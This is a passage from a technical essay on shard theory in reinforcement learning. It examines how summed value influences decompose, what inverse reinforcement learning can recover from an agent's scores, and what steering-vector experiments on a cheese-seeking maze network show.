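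The formula also assumes that the agents chose their actions independently in the training data. Wang and colleagues argue that a simple formula is unlikely without this assumption, because such a formula would solve a large class of regression problems that have no known general solution. They show that a sum can fail badly when it can't represent the true payoffs. In a two-state game with a discount above 0.8, the values grew without limit when the data came from random behaviour. When most of the data came from the agents' current policy, there was a stable solution that gave the best behaviour.

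### When every component scores the same action

A team's training data include cases where agent 1 changed its action while agent 2 did not, and these cases determine each component's preferences. Shards have no such cases because they all score the one action the whole agent takes. For a sum of influences, the arbitrary term can therefore depend on the action as well as the state, becoming wᵢ(s, a), as long as these terms cancel for each action. Training determines the total for L, R and M, but it need not determine which action any single influence prefers.

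All three pairs of influences in this table give the fork its true values:

| Split | Scores of one influence for L, R and M | Scores of the other | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.5, 0.5, 0.45 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.45 | 1, 1, 0.9 |
| By good, with a coin toss in the second state | 1, 0, 0.45 | 0, 1, 0.45 | 1, 1, 0.9 |
| Lopsided | 0.2, 0.2, 0.85 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.05 | 1, 1, 0.9 |

The three agents behave identically as long as they add both influences, but removing one influence affects them differently. Under the even split, removing either influence doesn't change the ranking. Under the split by good, removing the influence for B leaves an agent that takes L and ignores R, as one would hope. Under the lopsided split, removing the influence with scores of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.05 makes the agent choose M, while removing the other one leaves the ranking correct.

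Taking the maximum is no safer. Under the lopsided split, the higher of the two influences' scores is 0.8 for L, 0.8 for R and 0.85 for M, so the agent chooses M and loses 0.1. Generalized policy improvement gives no guarantee here, because neither influence is close to the value of any policy for the reward A plus B.

Ordinary training can produce the lopsided split. Suppose one influence starts with scores of −0.3, −0.3 and 0.4 for L, R and M, and the other starts with the opposite scores, so their total is 0 for every action. With equal gates, learning from a shared squared error adds 0.5, 0.5 and 0.45 to both, which gives the lopsided scores. Two influences that start at 0 end with the even split. The two agents differ only in their starting scores, and an observer watching their actions throughout training could not tell them apart.

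For an agent trained by policy gradient, the reward determines even less, because the total logits only have to make good actions likely and don't have to equal values.

Splitting the reward instead of the scores leaves the same freedom. Grimm and Singh (2019), in *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions*, note that there are infinitely many ways to split any reward into parts that add up to it. For example, one can give each of n parts an equal share, or give everything to one part and nothing to the rest. Zohar, Mannor and Tennenholtz (2021), in *Locality Matters*, use the second split to prove that a decomposition always exists. For every such decomposition, the parts' values under a shared policy add up to the correct total, so one can't use the theorem about shared-policy values to tell which decomposition an agent has learned, if any.

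Researchers who want a meaningful split have to build it into the training objective. Grimm and Singh train a network to divide the reward so that pursuing one part earns much of that part and little of the others. In a small grid with a reward in each corner, some runs learned four parts with one corner in each. Other runs put three or all four corners into a single part, and Grimm and Singh had to reweight the objective to make this less common. *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also adds a term to the training objective, which encourages the parts to favor different actions. Ordinary reinforcement learning has no such term, so something else would have to separate the influences. The most plausible candidate is that they are active in different situations.

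Training influences one at a time can show how much each contributes when joint training does not. Gershman describes a learner that keeps track of its uncertainty. After two cues have appeared only together, it has learned that their weights add up to 1. If cue A then appears alone and is followed by reward, the learner raises A's weight and, because of the known sum, lowers B's, even though B is absent. Animals sometimes do this. Plain gradient descent does not track how the two weights depend on each other. It would raise A from 0.5 to 1, leave B at 0.5, and predict 1.5 the next time the two appeared together.

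### Influences that are never active together

The main exception to everything above is when two influences are never active in the same training situation. The sum then always has only one nonzero term, so the common error is the active influence's own error, and the Rescorla-Wagner rule reduces to the older rule with a separate error for each cue. Each influence learns as if it were alone and can become a separately optimized component.

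Suppose an agent trains on two versions of the fork. In one, B is missing, so L is worth 1, R is worth 0 and M is worth 0.9. In the other, A is missing, so the values of L and R are swapped. The agent has one influence whose gate is open when A is present and another whose gate is open when B is present. With value-based learning, the same reward signal trains the first influence to score L, R and M at 1, 0 and 0.9, and the second to score them at 0, 1 and 0.9. These scores are the optimal value functions for A and for B.

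When the agent first reaches the ordinary fork, both gates open and the theorem about sums of separate optima applies exactly. M scores 1.8, and the agent chooses it. The agent has not learned to correct this choice because it has never been in a situation where the two influences could conflict.

Most training would fall somewhere between the extremes. Let c be the share of training situations in which both goods are present, and let the two single-good versions be equally common. Assume that the agent tries every action equally often and that an influence's scores stay the same whenever it is active. The true value of M is 0.9 in every version, so if both influences give M the score m, training minimizes

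c · (0.9 − 2m)² + (1 − c) · (0.9 − m)²

and the minimum is at

m = 0.9 · (1 + c) / (1 + 3c)

The scores for L and R fit all three versions perfectly, so they stay at 1 and 0. This gives the following results on the ordinary fork:

| Share of training with both goods present | Score for M from each influence | Sum for M | Choice when both goods are present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 1.8 | M |
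| 0.2 | 0.675 | 1.35 | M |
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 1.08 | M |
| 0.8 | 0.476 | 0.95 | L or R |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.9 | L or R |

The agent makes the mistake whenever c is below two thirds, so even an agent that encountered both goods together in half its training can still choose M. When c is 1, training determines only the sum, and influences with equal starting scores would each reach 0.45. Which theorem describes the agent therefore depends on co-activation. When co-activation is low, the influences resemble separately optimized components and their sum is too high, whereas when it is high, the sum is right but the separate scores may mean very little.

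This calculation isn't from the literature, and it makes two assumptions that could easily fail. The first is that an influence gives M the same score whether or not the other good is present. If the score could differ, the agent could learn the correct total for both goods together without affecting its scores elsewhere, and the error would be limited to combinations it had never met. The second is that the agent tries its actions equally often. An agent that chooses its own actions soon prefers L or R when only one good is present, and rarely tries M. When both are present, it keeps choosing M for as long as M's total is too high, and each attempt lowers that total. The experience that matters most then comes almost entirely from cases where both goods are present, which fits Wang and colleagues' finding that sums behave better when the data come from the agents' current policy.

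Co-activation can also be one-sided. Suppose cue B appears only with cue A, and reward follows A whether or not B is present. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, A ends at 1 and B at 0, even though reward follows B every time. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) analyses the same arrangement in classifiers, where one feature is in every example of a class and another is in only some of them. Learning the common feature hinders learning of the rarer one. In one experiment, the researchers brightened photographs of dogs and darkened those of cats, and the network learned to classify them by brightness alone. A shard that is active only alongside a more general one could lose its influence in this way, however reliable it is.

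Influences that are never active together can still fail to become separately optimal for different goods, because what an influence learns also depends on the states that follow. If one influence controls the first state of the fork and another controls the second, the score for M in the first state depends on what the second influence leads the agent to do. The first influence then learns 1, 1 and 0.9, the values of the total reward under the whole agent's policy. An influence can become optimal for A alone only if it is the only one active along the whole path to the reward and A is the only good on that path.

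An experiment with an agent that had nine policy heads illustrates the last condition. In *Diversity Through Exclusion (DTE)*, Sunehag, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2023) placed the agent in a maze with green, blue and red mushrooms, which gave rewards of 0.75, 1 and 1.25 per step while the agent digested them. The red one was the hardest to reach. One randomly chosen head controlled the agent in each episode, so no two were ever active together. The heads shared the layers that processed the images, but in the baseline version each learned only from its own episodes. All nine settled on the blue mushroom. Because the heads acted separately, each learned a complete solution to the shared reward, but since they all faced the same maze, training did not push them to specialize.

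To spread the heads out, the researchers added a second update. Whenever one head acted, the others trained on the same observations and actions with every reward replaced by 0. Two heads then stayed with green, two with blue, and five moved to red. Under this rule, a head's value for an action is roughly the expected return multiplied by the probability that this head is the one acting. A record of which head had acted was enough to determine the split. An ordinary agent whose influences act together has no such record, so the split depends on its starting scores and on how often each influence was active without the others.

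With policy gradients, influences that train apart become separately optimized in a weaker sense. An influence that is always active alone can learn to prefer the best actions in its own situations, but without entropy regularization, the gaps between its logits can keep growing. The logits rank the best action correctly but don't measure how much better it is. If two such influences later become active together, the one that has trained for longer may outweigh the other because its logits are larger.

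## Treating any influence as optimal for some reward

The theorems about separately optimized components require each component to be optimal for some reward, but they don't restrict what that reward is. Any bounded function that scores actions is optimal for some reward, which a simple formula gives. So every influence meets this assumption, including those that joint training can produce that are not value functions for the training reward under any policy.

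This reply is correct, but the theorems are then about the reward that the formula produces, which may have little to do with the reward the agent received.

### From scores back to a reward

Take any bounded function f that scores actions, and a discount γ below 1. Its reconstructed reward is

R_f(s, a) = f(s, a) − γ · E[max over a′ of f(s′, a′)]

where E averages over the possible next states s′, and the maximum counts as 0 once the episode has ended. The optimal value function for R_f is the function Q that satisfies

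Q(s, a) = R_f(s, a) + γ · E[max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)]

If we substitute f for Q on the right, the two maxima cancel and leave f, so f is a solution. It is the only bounded solution, because the largest gap between any two would be at most γ times itself, and so must be 0. Therefore f is the optimal value function for R_f. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) uses this argument to study why small changes in reward can change a language model's behaviour abruptly.

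The formula comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a reward from behaviour. In *A cascaded supervised learning approach to inverse reinforcement learning*, Klein, Piot and colleagues (2013) trained a classifier to predict an expert's actions, then calculated a reward from its scores. According to *Around Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Score-based Classification*, a reward can be calculated this way from any classifier that chooses by score. Such a classifier learns by imitation and never receives a reward, so being able to calculate a reward from its scores is not evidence that reward shaped them.

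In *IQ-Learn*, Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021) use a version for entropy-regularized agents, called the inverse soft Bellman operator. It replaces the maximum with the expected value of the next state under a policy π, including the bonus for randomness. They prove that for a fixed π, score functions and rewards correspond one to one. Their method learns only the scores and calculates the reward afterwards. On standard benchmarks, these rewards correlated strongly with the true ones.

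Researchers have applied the same idea to language models. *Direct Value Optimization* (2025) restates a result by Rafailov and colleagues that any language model is an optimal soft Q-function under some reward. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes how Li and colleagues extract an "endogenous reward" from the logits of models trained only to predict the next token. They assume that the training text shows nearly optimal behaviour. Without that assumption, the formula would not make the reward meaningful.

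### What the theorems then tell us

The formula recovers the original rewards from the fork's separately optimized components. The component for A gives M a score of 0.9 and its best action in the second state a score of 1, so its reconstructed reward for M is 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0. L and R end the episode, so their rewards equal their scores, 1 and 0. These are the rewards for A, and the other component likewise gives the rewards for B.

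But in their sum, M scores 1.8 and each good in the second state scores 1, so the reward reconstructed for M is 1.8 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The whole agent acts as if M itself gave a reward of 0.9, though its actual reward is 0.

In general, let hᵢ(s, a) = gᵢ(s) · fᵢ(s, a) be what influence i adds to the logits, and let F be the total. None of these papers applies the formula to the parts of a sum, but subtracting one reconstruction from the other gives

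Σᵢ R_hᵢ(s, a) = R_F(s, a) − γ · E[D(s′)]

D(s) = Σᵢ max over a of hᵢ(s, a) − max over a of F(s, a)

We call D the disagreement in a state. It is never negative, because no action can give the total more than the sum of the influences' separate maximums. It is 0 exactly when some action is best for every influence. So the influences' rewards add up to the whole's reward only where the influences share a best action in the states that follow. In the second state of the fork, the disagreement is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and discounting it gives the extra 0.9.

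The next table gives the formula's results for this pair and for two pairs whose scores add up to the fork's true values. In the coin-toss pair, each influence has learned the value of its own good for an agent that tosses a coin in the second state. In the lopsided pair, the influences score M at 0.85 and 0.05, and I assume both score each good in the second state at 0.5.

| Pair of influences | Reward for M from one influence | From the other | Sum | From the total scores |
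|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately optimized | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Coin toss | −0.45 | −0.45 | −0.9 | 0 |
| Lopsided | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |

The formula assumes that each coin-toss influence's preferred action will be taken in the second state, which would make M worth 0.9. Each influence scores M at only 0.45, so the formula gives M a reward of −0.45 for each influence, or −0.9 in total. By the theorem, the sum of the separate optimal values is never below the optimal value for the summed rewards. Here the optimal value of M is −0.9 + 0.9 = 0, while the two scores add up to 0.9, so the agent overestimates M by 0.9. This is true for the reconstructed rewards, but the agent's scores are exactly right for the reward A plus B.

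The lopsided pair has no disagreement, and its rewards add up correctly. Yet one influence appears to favor M and the other to disfavor it, and this difference may come only from the scores they happened to start with.

The formula keeps an influence's errors but moves them from the value to the reward. If r is the training reward, r − R_f is exactly the amount by which f fails to satisfy the recursion for r. Xu proves that the optimal values for two rewards differ by at most the largest difference between the rewards, divided by 1 − γ. So if R_f is close to r, f is close to the optimal value function for r. Otherwise, calling f optimal for R_f doesn't make the agent better at earning r.

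One can also reconstruct a reward with the agent's own policy in place of the maximum:

R_f^π(s, a) = f(s, a) − γ · E[f(s′, a′)]

where a′ is the action the agent takes next. There is no maximum here, so the parts' rewards always add up to the whole's. For the coin-toss influence, M gets 0.45 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0, as it should. But now every influence is also a shared-policy value function for some reward. Even the lopsided influences qualify, with the same rewards of 0.4 and −0.4 for M. If any influence can count as either kind of component, being optimal "for some reward" tells us very little about it.

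### Why the scores don't fix the reward

The reconstructed reward depends on where actions lead and on the discount. Suppose an influence always scores M at 0.9, wherever M leads, and someone empties the second state. If the influence scores everything in the empty state at 0, its reconstructed reward for M rises from 0 to 0.9. The formula now attributes a different goal to the influence, although its score for M hasn't changed. With a discount of 0, the reconstructed reward is the score itself, so every influence is optimal for a reward equal to its own scores.

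Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, connect this to an argument by the economist Robert Lucas. People change how they make decisions when the rules of the economy change, so their past behaviour can be a poor guide to what they will do under new rules. A reward is worth looking for because it might stay the same when the environment changes. If the reconstructed reward changes too, it is no better than a description of past behaviour.

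Another problem is that the formula needs values, while a softmax policy fixes its logits only up to a constant in each state, as *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) notes. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, gives the consequence. One can add any number Φ(s) to every value in state s and change the reward to

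r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ · E[Φ(s′)]

without changing the policy. On the fork, adding 5 in the second state raises the reward for each good there from 1 to 6 and lowers the reward for M from 0 to −4.5. M is still worth −4.5 + 0.9 × 6 = 0.9. But if M took two steps to reach the second state instead of one, the new reward would make it worth −4.5 + 0.81 × 6 = 0.36, and the original would make it worth 0.81. Two rewards that fit the old behaviour equally well make different predictions about a new environment.

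Logits also don't determine the temperature, because doubling both the rewards and the temperature leaves the logits unchanged. Strong preferences with a lot of randomness therefore look the same as weak preferences with little randomness. A single influence is less constrained than the whole policy, because another influence can offset its score for each action.

Cao and colleagues prove how many rewards fit one policy. Suppose the dynamics, the discount and the temperature τ are known, and the policy gives every action some probability. For any function v of the state, there is exactly one reward that makes the policy optimal and v its value function:

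r(s, a) = τ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ · E[v(s′)]

So there is one free number for each state. The fork has five rewards, three in the first state and two in the second, but the probabilities provide only two independent numbers in the first state and one in the second. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends such results to much more general state and action spaces, and notes that rewards can also differ freely on anything the optimal policy has no chance of reaching. Without entropy regularization the problem is worse, since a reward of 0 everywhere makes every policy optimal.

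Economists usually deal with the free numbers by assuming that they know the reward for one action in every state, such as replacing the engine in a well-known model of bus maintenance. Kang shows that this assumption is enough to determine all the other rewards. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning is designed to learn the free numbers instead. According to Kang, it recovers the reward only if the reward depends on the state alone, actions have deterministic outcomes, the states are suitably connected, and training reaches its exact solution. An influence whose reward depends on the agent's action would break the first condition.

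Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how to carry a reward from one environment to another. They too must choose a convention before the reward is defined. They find that inferring the reward first and then using it in the new environment passes errors from the first step directly into the new values. Solving for both environments together removes most of this effect when the errors are small.

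### When the reward means something

A second environment can supply the missing information. Cao and colleagues consider two agents with the same reward but different dynamics or discounts. If the two environments differ enough in how actions affect future states, either exactly one reward fits both agents, up to a constant, or none does. Testing in two environments can therefore show that an influence isn't optimal for any reward, which testing in one can almost never do.

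The fork shows how this works. Suppose M reaches the second state after one step in one environment and after two in another, and we can measure only the differences between an influence's scores in the first state. Let V be what the second state is worth to the influence, and let m be how much more M pays than L. A separately optimized component for A scores M below L by 0.1 in the first environment and by 0.19 in the second, so

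m + 0.9V = −0.1

m + 0.81V = −0.19

The solution, V = 1 and m = −1, is correct because L yields one unit of A and M yields none. With a delay of three steps, the same reward predicts a difference of −1 + 0.729 = −0.271. If the influence gives a different score at that delay, no single reward of this kind fits all three environments.

In practice, the environments should differ a lot. Solving these equations for V means dividing by 0.09, which makes any measurement error about 11 times larger. Comparing delays of one and six steps would make the error only 2.7 times larger. Cao and colleagues give the same warning in general terms.

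Even a large change of environment may add no information about the reward. Adamczyk and colleagues point out that two environments can't identify a reward if adjustments of the kind Kang describes, one for each environment, lead to the same new reward. But exact identification isn't always necessary. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that rewards transfer without it if the environments' tables of transition probabilities are linearly independent.

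Varying only the delay wouldn't reveal the mistake in the sum of separate optima. The sum scores M above L by 0.8 after one step and by 0.62 after two, which gives V = 2 and m = −1. A delay of three steps also fits these values. The agent looks as if it values goods in the second state twice as much, and only changing which goods are available there would show that this is wrong.

This table gives the reconstructed reward for M, using the maximum, when the second state contains both goods and when it contains only A. The values hold if the agent has learned both versions and can tell them apart, and if the coin-toss agent takes A when nothing else is available.

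| Scores | Both goods available | Only A available |
|---|---|---|
| Separately optimized influence for A | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of the separately optimized influences | 0.9 | 0 |
| Coin-toss influence for A | −0.45 | 0 |
| Sum of the coin-toss influences | 0 | 0 |

When components are optimized separately, each part has a stable reward but the whole doesn't. With shared-policy values, only the whole has a stable reward, except that the coin-toss influence has one too if we reconstruct its reward using the agent's own policy. Stability can therefore help us tell which kind of component an influence is, and so which theorem applies to it.

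The reward also has to be simple. If the agent can tell the environments apart, one could always write a single reward that lists a separate value for every action in every environment, but it would count as stable only because it covers each environment separately. "One unit for each unit of A" is a much stronger claim. Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2014), in *Boosted and Reward-regularized Classification for Apprenticeship Learning*, build a preference for simple rewards into training. They penalize the average size of the reconstructed reward to favour scores whose reward is 0 at most steps. Average size isn't always a good measure of simplicity, though. Over the fork's five actions, it is 0.4 for the separately optimized influence for A and 0.36 for the lopsided influence that favours M, even though the first has a nonzero reward for only two actions and the second for all five. Counting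 the nonzero rewards would work better here.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that neither preferring simpler explanations nor observing an agent in more environments can settle what it wants. They describe an agent as a reward combined with a planner that turns the reward into behaviour. If the planner is unknown, any reward fits any behaviour. One of the simplest explanations is always a planner that looks only at immediate reward, paired with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does. Another reverses the reward and has the planner seek the lowest total.

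I think this objection is right about which reward an influence is "really" optimizing, but it matters much less here, because the theorems require the component to be optimal and so specify the planner. We only need to test whether one reward, combined with that planner, predicts the influence's scores in environments we didn't use to infer the reward. A reward that only lists past actions predicts nothing about new ones. An influence that optimizes for A with some systematic bias would fail this test, as it should, because the theorems don't cover it.

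The test should compare scores rather than choices because, as Xu shows, an arbitrarily small change in reward can switch a deterministic agent between tied actions, such as L and R on the fork.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) suggests a way to handle imperfect influences. It measures how well a utility function, such as +1 for getting some cheese and −1 for not getting it, predicts a policy. The comparison covers agents at every attainable level of success, so a policy can count as goal-directed without being optimal. One could apply this measure to a single influence by turning its scores into a policy with a softmax. The result would be a matter of degree. An influence whose scores in new environments are mostly predictable from one simple reward is close to a separately optimized component, even if the fit is never exact.

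## What interventions on a jointly trained maze agent show

The most direct way to learn what an influence is would be to isolate one inside a trained agent and test it in new environments. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) has come closest. It studied a network trained to find cheese in mazes and changed the network's internal activity while it ran. One change weakened the network's pursuit of cheese, another strengthened its pull toward a corner, and the two seemed to combine. Nobody seems to have published an independent replication, though later studies have trained similar agents.

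### One reward and two goals

Langosco and colleagues had trained the 3.5-million-parameter network with PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, on 100,000 randomly generated mazes. The network receives an image of the maze and gives probabilities for moving in each of four directions or staying put. The only reward was 10 for reaching the cheese, which ended the episode. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares in the top-right corner.

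When the cheese can be anywhere, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes goes to the corner instead. It behaves as if it had two goals, although reaching the corner never had a separate reward.

Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes that have a decision square, where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner separate. They predicted the network's choice from three features: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. The predictions were right 82.4 percent of the time, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing that the network would reach the cheese.

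The number of steps to the cheese is weak evidence for a gate, because any agent that discounts later rewards will value cheese less when it is more steps away. The straight-line distance is better evidence, since discounting depends on steps, not visual closeness. Mini and colleagues conclude that visual closeness activates the cheese goal. But leaving straight-line distance out of their analysis lowers its accuracy only to 81.7 percent. When they ran the same analysis on 13 networks, the effect of this distance was zero in three and slightly reversed in one.

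The distance from the cheese to the corner matters more. Without it, accuracy falls to 75.9 percent. In all 13 networks, cheese was less attractive when it was far from the corner. A longer detour doesn't explain this, because the analysis already accounts for the number of steps to the cheese. A gate that opens most for cheese in familiar places would explain it, and shard theorists would expect such a gate.

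In training, going to the corner was a good policy for getting cheese. When the cheese is elsewhere, an agent that goes to the corner and stays there earns nothing, and an agent using generalized policy improvement (GPI) with accurate values would prefer the cheese. If we read the network's preference for the corner as a value, that value's error in such mazes can be as large as the reward itself, so Theorem 1 gives no useful guarantee for GPI there.

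### Channels that track the cheese

About halfway through the network, its activity forms 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid that roughly maps onto the maze. Mini and colleagues looked through them and found 11 that peaked where the cheese was. They then replaced the activity in these channels with activity from another maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, the replacement should affect the agent's actions only when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze. Across 200 mazes, it changed the most likely action at the decision square 40 percent of the time when the cheese was elsewhere and 11 percent when it was in the same place.

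Another measure gave a weaker result. Across every open square in 30 mazes, the action probabilities changed by an average of 1.26 percent when the other maze's cheese was in a random place and 0.88 percent when it was in the same place. For 11 other channels chosen at random, the changes were 0.54 and 0.60 percent. This average could hide large changes at a few important squares, but the original 11 channels clearly carry some other information as well.

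Mini and colleagues could also redirect the network by setting one activation out of 32,768 to a large value. The network then often went to the corresponding place in the maze, especially if it was near the usual route to the corner. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better, and moving the real cheese worked better still, so the network must have other circuits for finding cheese. Nobody has isolated a part of it that could serve as the cheese term in the gated sum.

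### Steering vectors

A steering vector is a fixed pattern of activity that an experimenter adds to a network's activity as it runs. To make the cheese vector, Mini and colleagues ran the network with the agent at the starting square, once with cheese in the maze and once without, and took the difference in activity. To make the corner vector, they altered a maze so that the agent could get further into the top-right corner, and subtracted the activity for the original maze from the activity for the altered one. They added or subtracted these vectors at every square the agent visited.

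Across 100 mazes, subtracting the cheese vector made the network much less likely to turn toward the cheese at the decision square, and adding the corner vector made it more likely to head for the corner. Adding the cheese vector or subtracting the corner vector had little effect.

Applying both successful changes at once made the network ignore the cheese and go to the corner. Turner, who supervised the study, wrote in a forum post that the vectors have "roughly additive effects". The evidence is a set of pictures of the network's preferred moves, with no measurement of how closely the effects add. According to a more cautious heading in the paper's appendix, the two vectors "sometimes" do not interfere destructively.

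A commenter under Turner's post proposed a proper test. Let z(s, t) be the output of some later part of the network after adding s times the cheese vector and t times the corner vector. The effects add if

z(s, t) − z(0, 0) = [z(s, 0) − z(0, 0)] + [z(0, t) − z(0, 0)]

A test of the gated sum should use the logits as z, because probabilities can hide additivity. Suppose the agent has two possible actions, each with a probability of 50 percent, and each of two edits multiplies the odds of the first action by nine. One edit raises that action's probability to 90 percent, and both together raise it to 98.8 percent. The second edit adds far less probability than the first, although it adds the same amount to the logit.

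Passing this test wouldn't prove that the network's own influences add, because almost any network responds additively to small enough edits, whatever its internal structure.

The one-way effects are a problem for the simplest additive account. On that account, adding the cheese vector should raise the logits for cheese by about as much as subtracting it lowers them. The asymmetry could arise partly because an action that is already very likely can't become much more likely. The effects also aren't always one-way. In a network trained with cheese in a six-by-six block, Turner found a maze where adding the cheese vector increased cheese-seeking.

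### Perception or value

Some of Turner's readers suggested that the vectors change what the network perceives, not its values. On this account, adding the corner vector makes the network act as if there were a path all the way into the corner, and subtracting it does nothing where there was no such path. Subtracting the cheese vector would hide the cheese from the network, and adding it would signal cheese where the network has already detected some.

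This explains the one-way effects, and Mini and colleagues report two findings that support it. In many mazes, but not all, subtracting the cheese vector led to the same behaviour as removing the cheese. And a cheese vector made in one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first. If subtracting the vector weakened cheese-seeking in general, the cheese's position shouldn't matter. The corner vector worked across many mazes, but this fits either account because the corner is always in the same part of the image.

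One commenter objected that the network might use the path only to calculate how attractive the corner is. If so, subtracting that attraction should have an effect whether or not there is a path. Editing a later layer might show whether the commenter is right, but Turner recalled that the cheese vector had given interesting results at only one layer. Turner says a network wants something if it "contextually influences the policy to steer towards" it, and an edit to perception could change what the network wants in this sense.

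A similar problem arises with language models that navigate grids. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that a move that is bad on the real grid may be sensible on the agent's inaccurate internal map. A bad move is therefore weak evidence that the agent lacks the goal.

For the theorems, the distinction matters because hiding a good changes the state, and every influence can respond to that. Removing an influence deletes one term from the sum and leaves the others as they were. The fork shows when the results differ. Suppose an agent has also learned the version of the fork without B, and we either hide B from it or remove its influence for B. (This comparison isn't from the maze papers.)

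| Change to the agent | Score for L | Score for R | Score for M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide B | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Remove the influence for B, if the influences are separately optimized | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Remove the influence for B, if each learned its value for an agent that tosses a coin | 1 | 0 | 0.45 |

The agent chooses L in every row, so an experimenter who recorded only choices would see no difference. With the score for M, the experimenter could distinguish a perceptual edit from the removal of a shared-policy influence, but not from the removal of a separately optimized one.

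The perceptual account also predicts the combined effect without assuming separate influences. An agent with one undivided value function for cheese and corner would go to the corner if the cheese seemed missing and the path there seemed clear. I think this is the main reason not to treat the combined vectors as evidence for a sum.

An edit might also change a plan. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes interventions on another trained agent's internal state that caused it to form and carry out worse plans. If edits to the maze network also changed its plans, the effects of two edits on its actions would depend on how the network turns plans into moves, and we would have no particular reason to expect those effects to add.

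Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026), in *Policy Gradient Steering*, explain why it is hard to isolate an agent's preferences by subtracting activity. They trained agents on a small grid with two routes to a goal. Where the routes split, the agent's activity is the same whichever route it then takes, so subtracting one from the other gives zero. A vector made from the activity along each whole route barely changed the probability of taking the upper route, from 0.43 to 0.41. Their method, which uses the policy gradient to find activity that makes the desired action more likely, raised the probability to 0.82. The maze vectors avoid identical activity because they come from two different images, but for the same reason they may mostly represent what the agent perceives.

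Poupart and colleagues also combined vectors in a chess network trained to predict human moves. They fitted one vector to each of three tactics, using 40 puzzles per tactic. Alone, a vector raised the log probability of the correct move in its own kind of puzzle by 0.40 on average. With all three active, the average gain was 0.80. So edits made separately can work well together, but testing whether their effects add would also require measuring each vector's effect on the other two kinds of puzzle. The vectors were also added to the network after training, whereas shards are supposed to form during training. Poupart and colleagues note that a vector's effect on behaviour doesn't establish what the vector means.

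### What a decision square can reveal

Turner later recalled that when he first wrote about shard theory, he had no empirical confirmation that real systems develop several situational shards. He cited the maze study as evidence found since then. It is reasonable to read the agent's behaviour as showing several such shards, but this is a weaker claim than saying that the shards' scores add or that the scores are values.

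The mazes are also a poor place to test how scores combine. They have no loops, so at a decision square each step toward the cheese is a step away from the corner. Suppose that two separately optimized components value the cheese at x and the corner at y, after discounting for the walk. Adding their scores gives

- x + γ²y for a step toward the cheese
- γ²x + y for a step toward the corner
- γx + γy for staying put

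If x is larger than y, the first score beats the second by (1 − γ²)(x − y) and the third by (1 − γ)(x − γy), so the agent goes for the cheese. Taking the maximum of the components' scores leads to the same choice. With x = 0.6, y = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the sums are 1.005, 0.986 and 0.99. Staying put scores a close second here because it keeps both options open, but it can never score highest. This calculation isn't in the paper either. The fruit-collecting agent of Laroche and colleagues, which got stuck against a wall, had three goals rather than two.

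So even if the maze network added separately optimized values, its most likely action at a decision square wouldn't show the overestimate that makes M attractive on the fork.

### Networks trained with other cheese regions

Langosco and colleagues trained 15 maze networks, each with a different size of region where the cheese could appear, from one-by-one to 15-by-15 squares. According to *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024), a larger region makes an agent more likely to learn to pursue the cheese itself. Turner predicted with 80 percent confidence that the cheese vector would work on at least half of the other networks, then tried it on them. Pictures of the networks' moves suggest that it worked on every network that regularly went out of its way for cheese. The two-by-two network rarely made such detours, and the one-by-one network never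 did.

The one-by-one network looks like a case of blocking. Its cheese was always in the same square, so going to the corner always earned the reward. But equally noticeable cues would have shared the credit, so if the cheese got none, the corner must have been much easier to learn or the network must have learned it first. The network may instead have a slight preference for cheese that its preference for the corner always outweighs, which might be visible in its logits. The evidence is indirect because nobody tracked the two influences as they formed.

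Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, built a similar maze environment and varied how often the two goals conflicted in training. With ordinary training, agents kept heading for the corner until the cheese was somewhere else in about 10 percent of training mazes. In a variant where the cheese usually lay on a dish instead of in the corner, separating the two in 1 percent of training mazes was enough to stop agents from heading for the dish.

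They also prove that rare conflicts may not be enough to correct an agent. If the best possible return is 1 and the goals conflict in a share α of the mazes, an agent that pursues only the wrong goal loses at most α. Training that stops within α of the optimum can therefore produce such an agent. In the cheese mazes, methods that favoured levels where the agent fell furthest short of the best return prevented this problem when only 1 percent of the underlying levels had a conflict. The calculation about co-activation on the fork was consistent with these results.

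### Preferences that add across features

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) is the closest later study of how such goals form. Brown and Young trained 298 agents to reach coloured shapes in small mazes. Some agents had one goal throughout, such as a red cross, and others switched to a second goal halfway. Every agent was then tested on 276 pairs of objects, including colours and shapes that had never been goals. The choices were fairly consistent, and a single score per object for each agent predicted which of two objects the agent would prefer in about 90 percent of held-out pairs, excluding near-ties.

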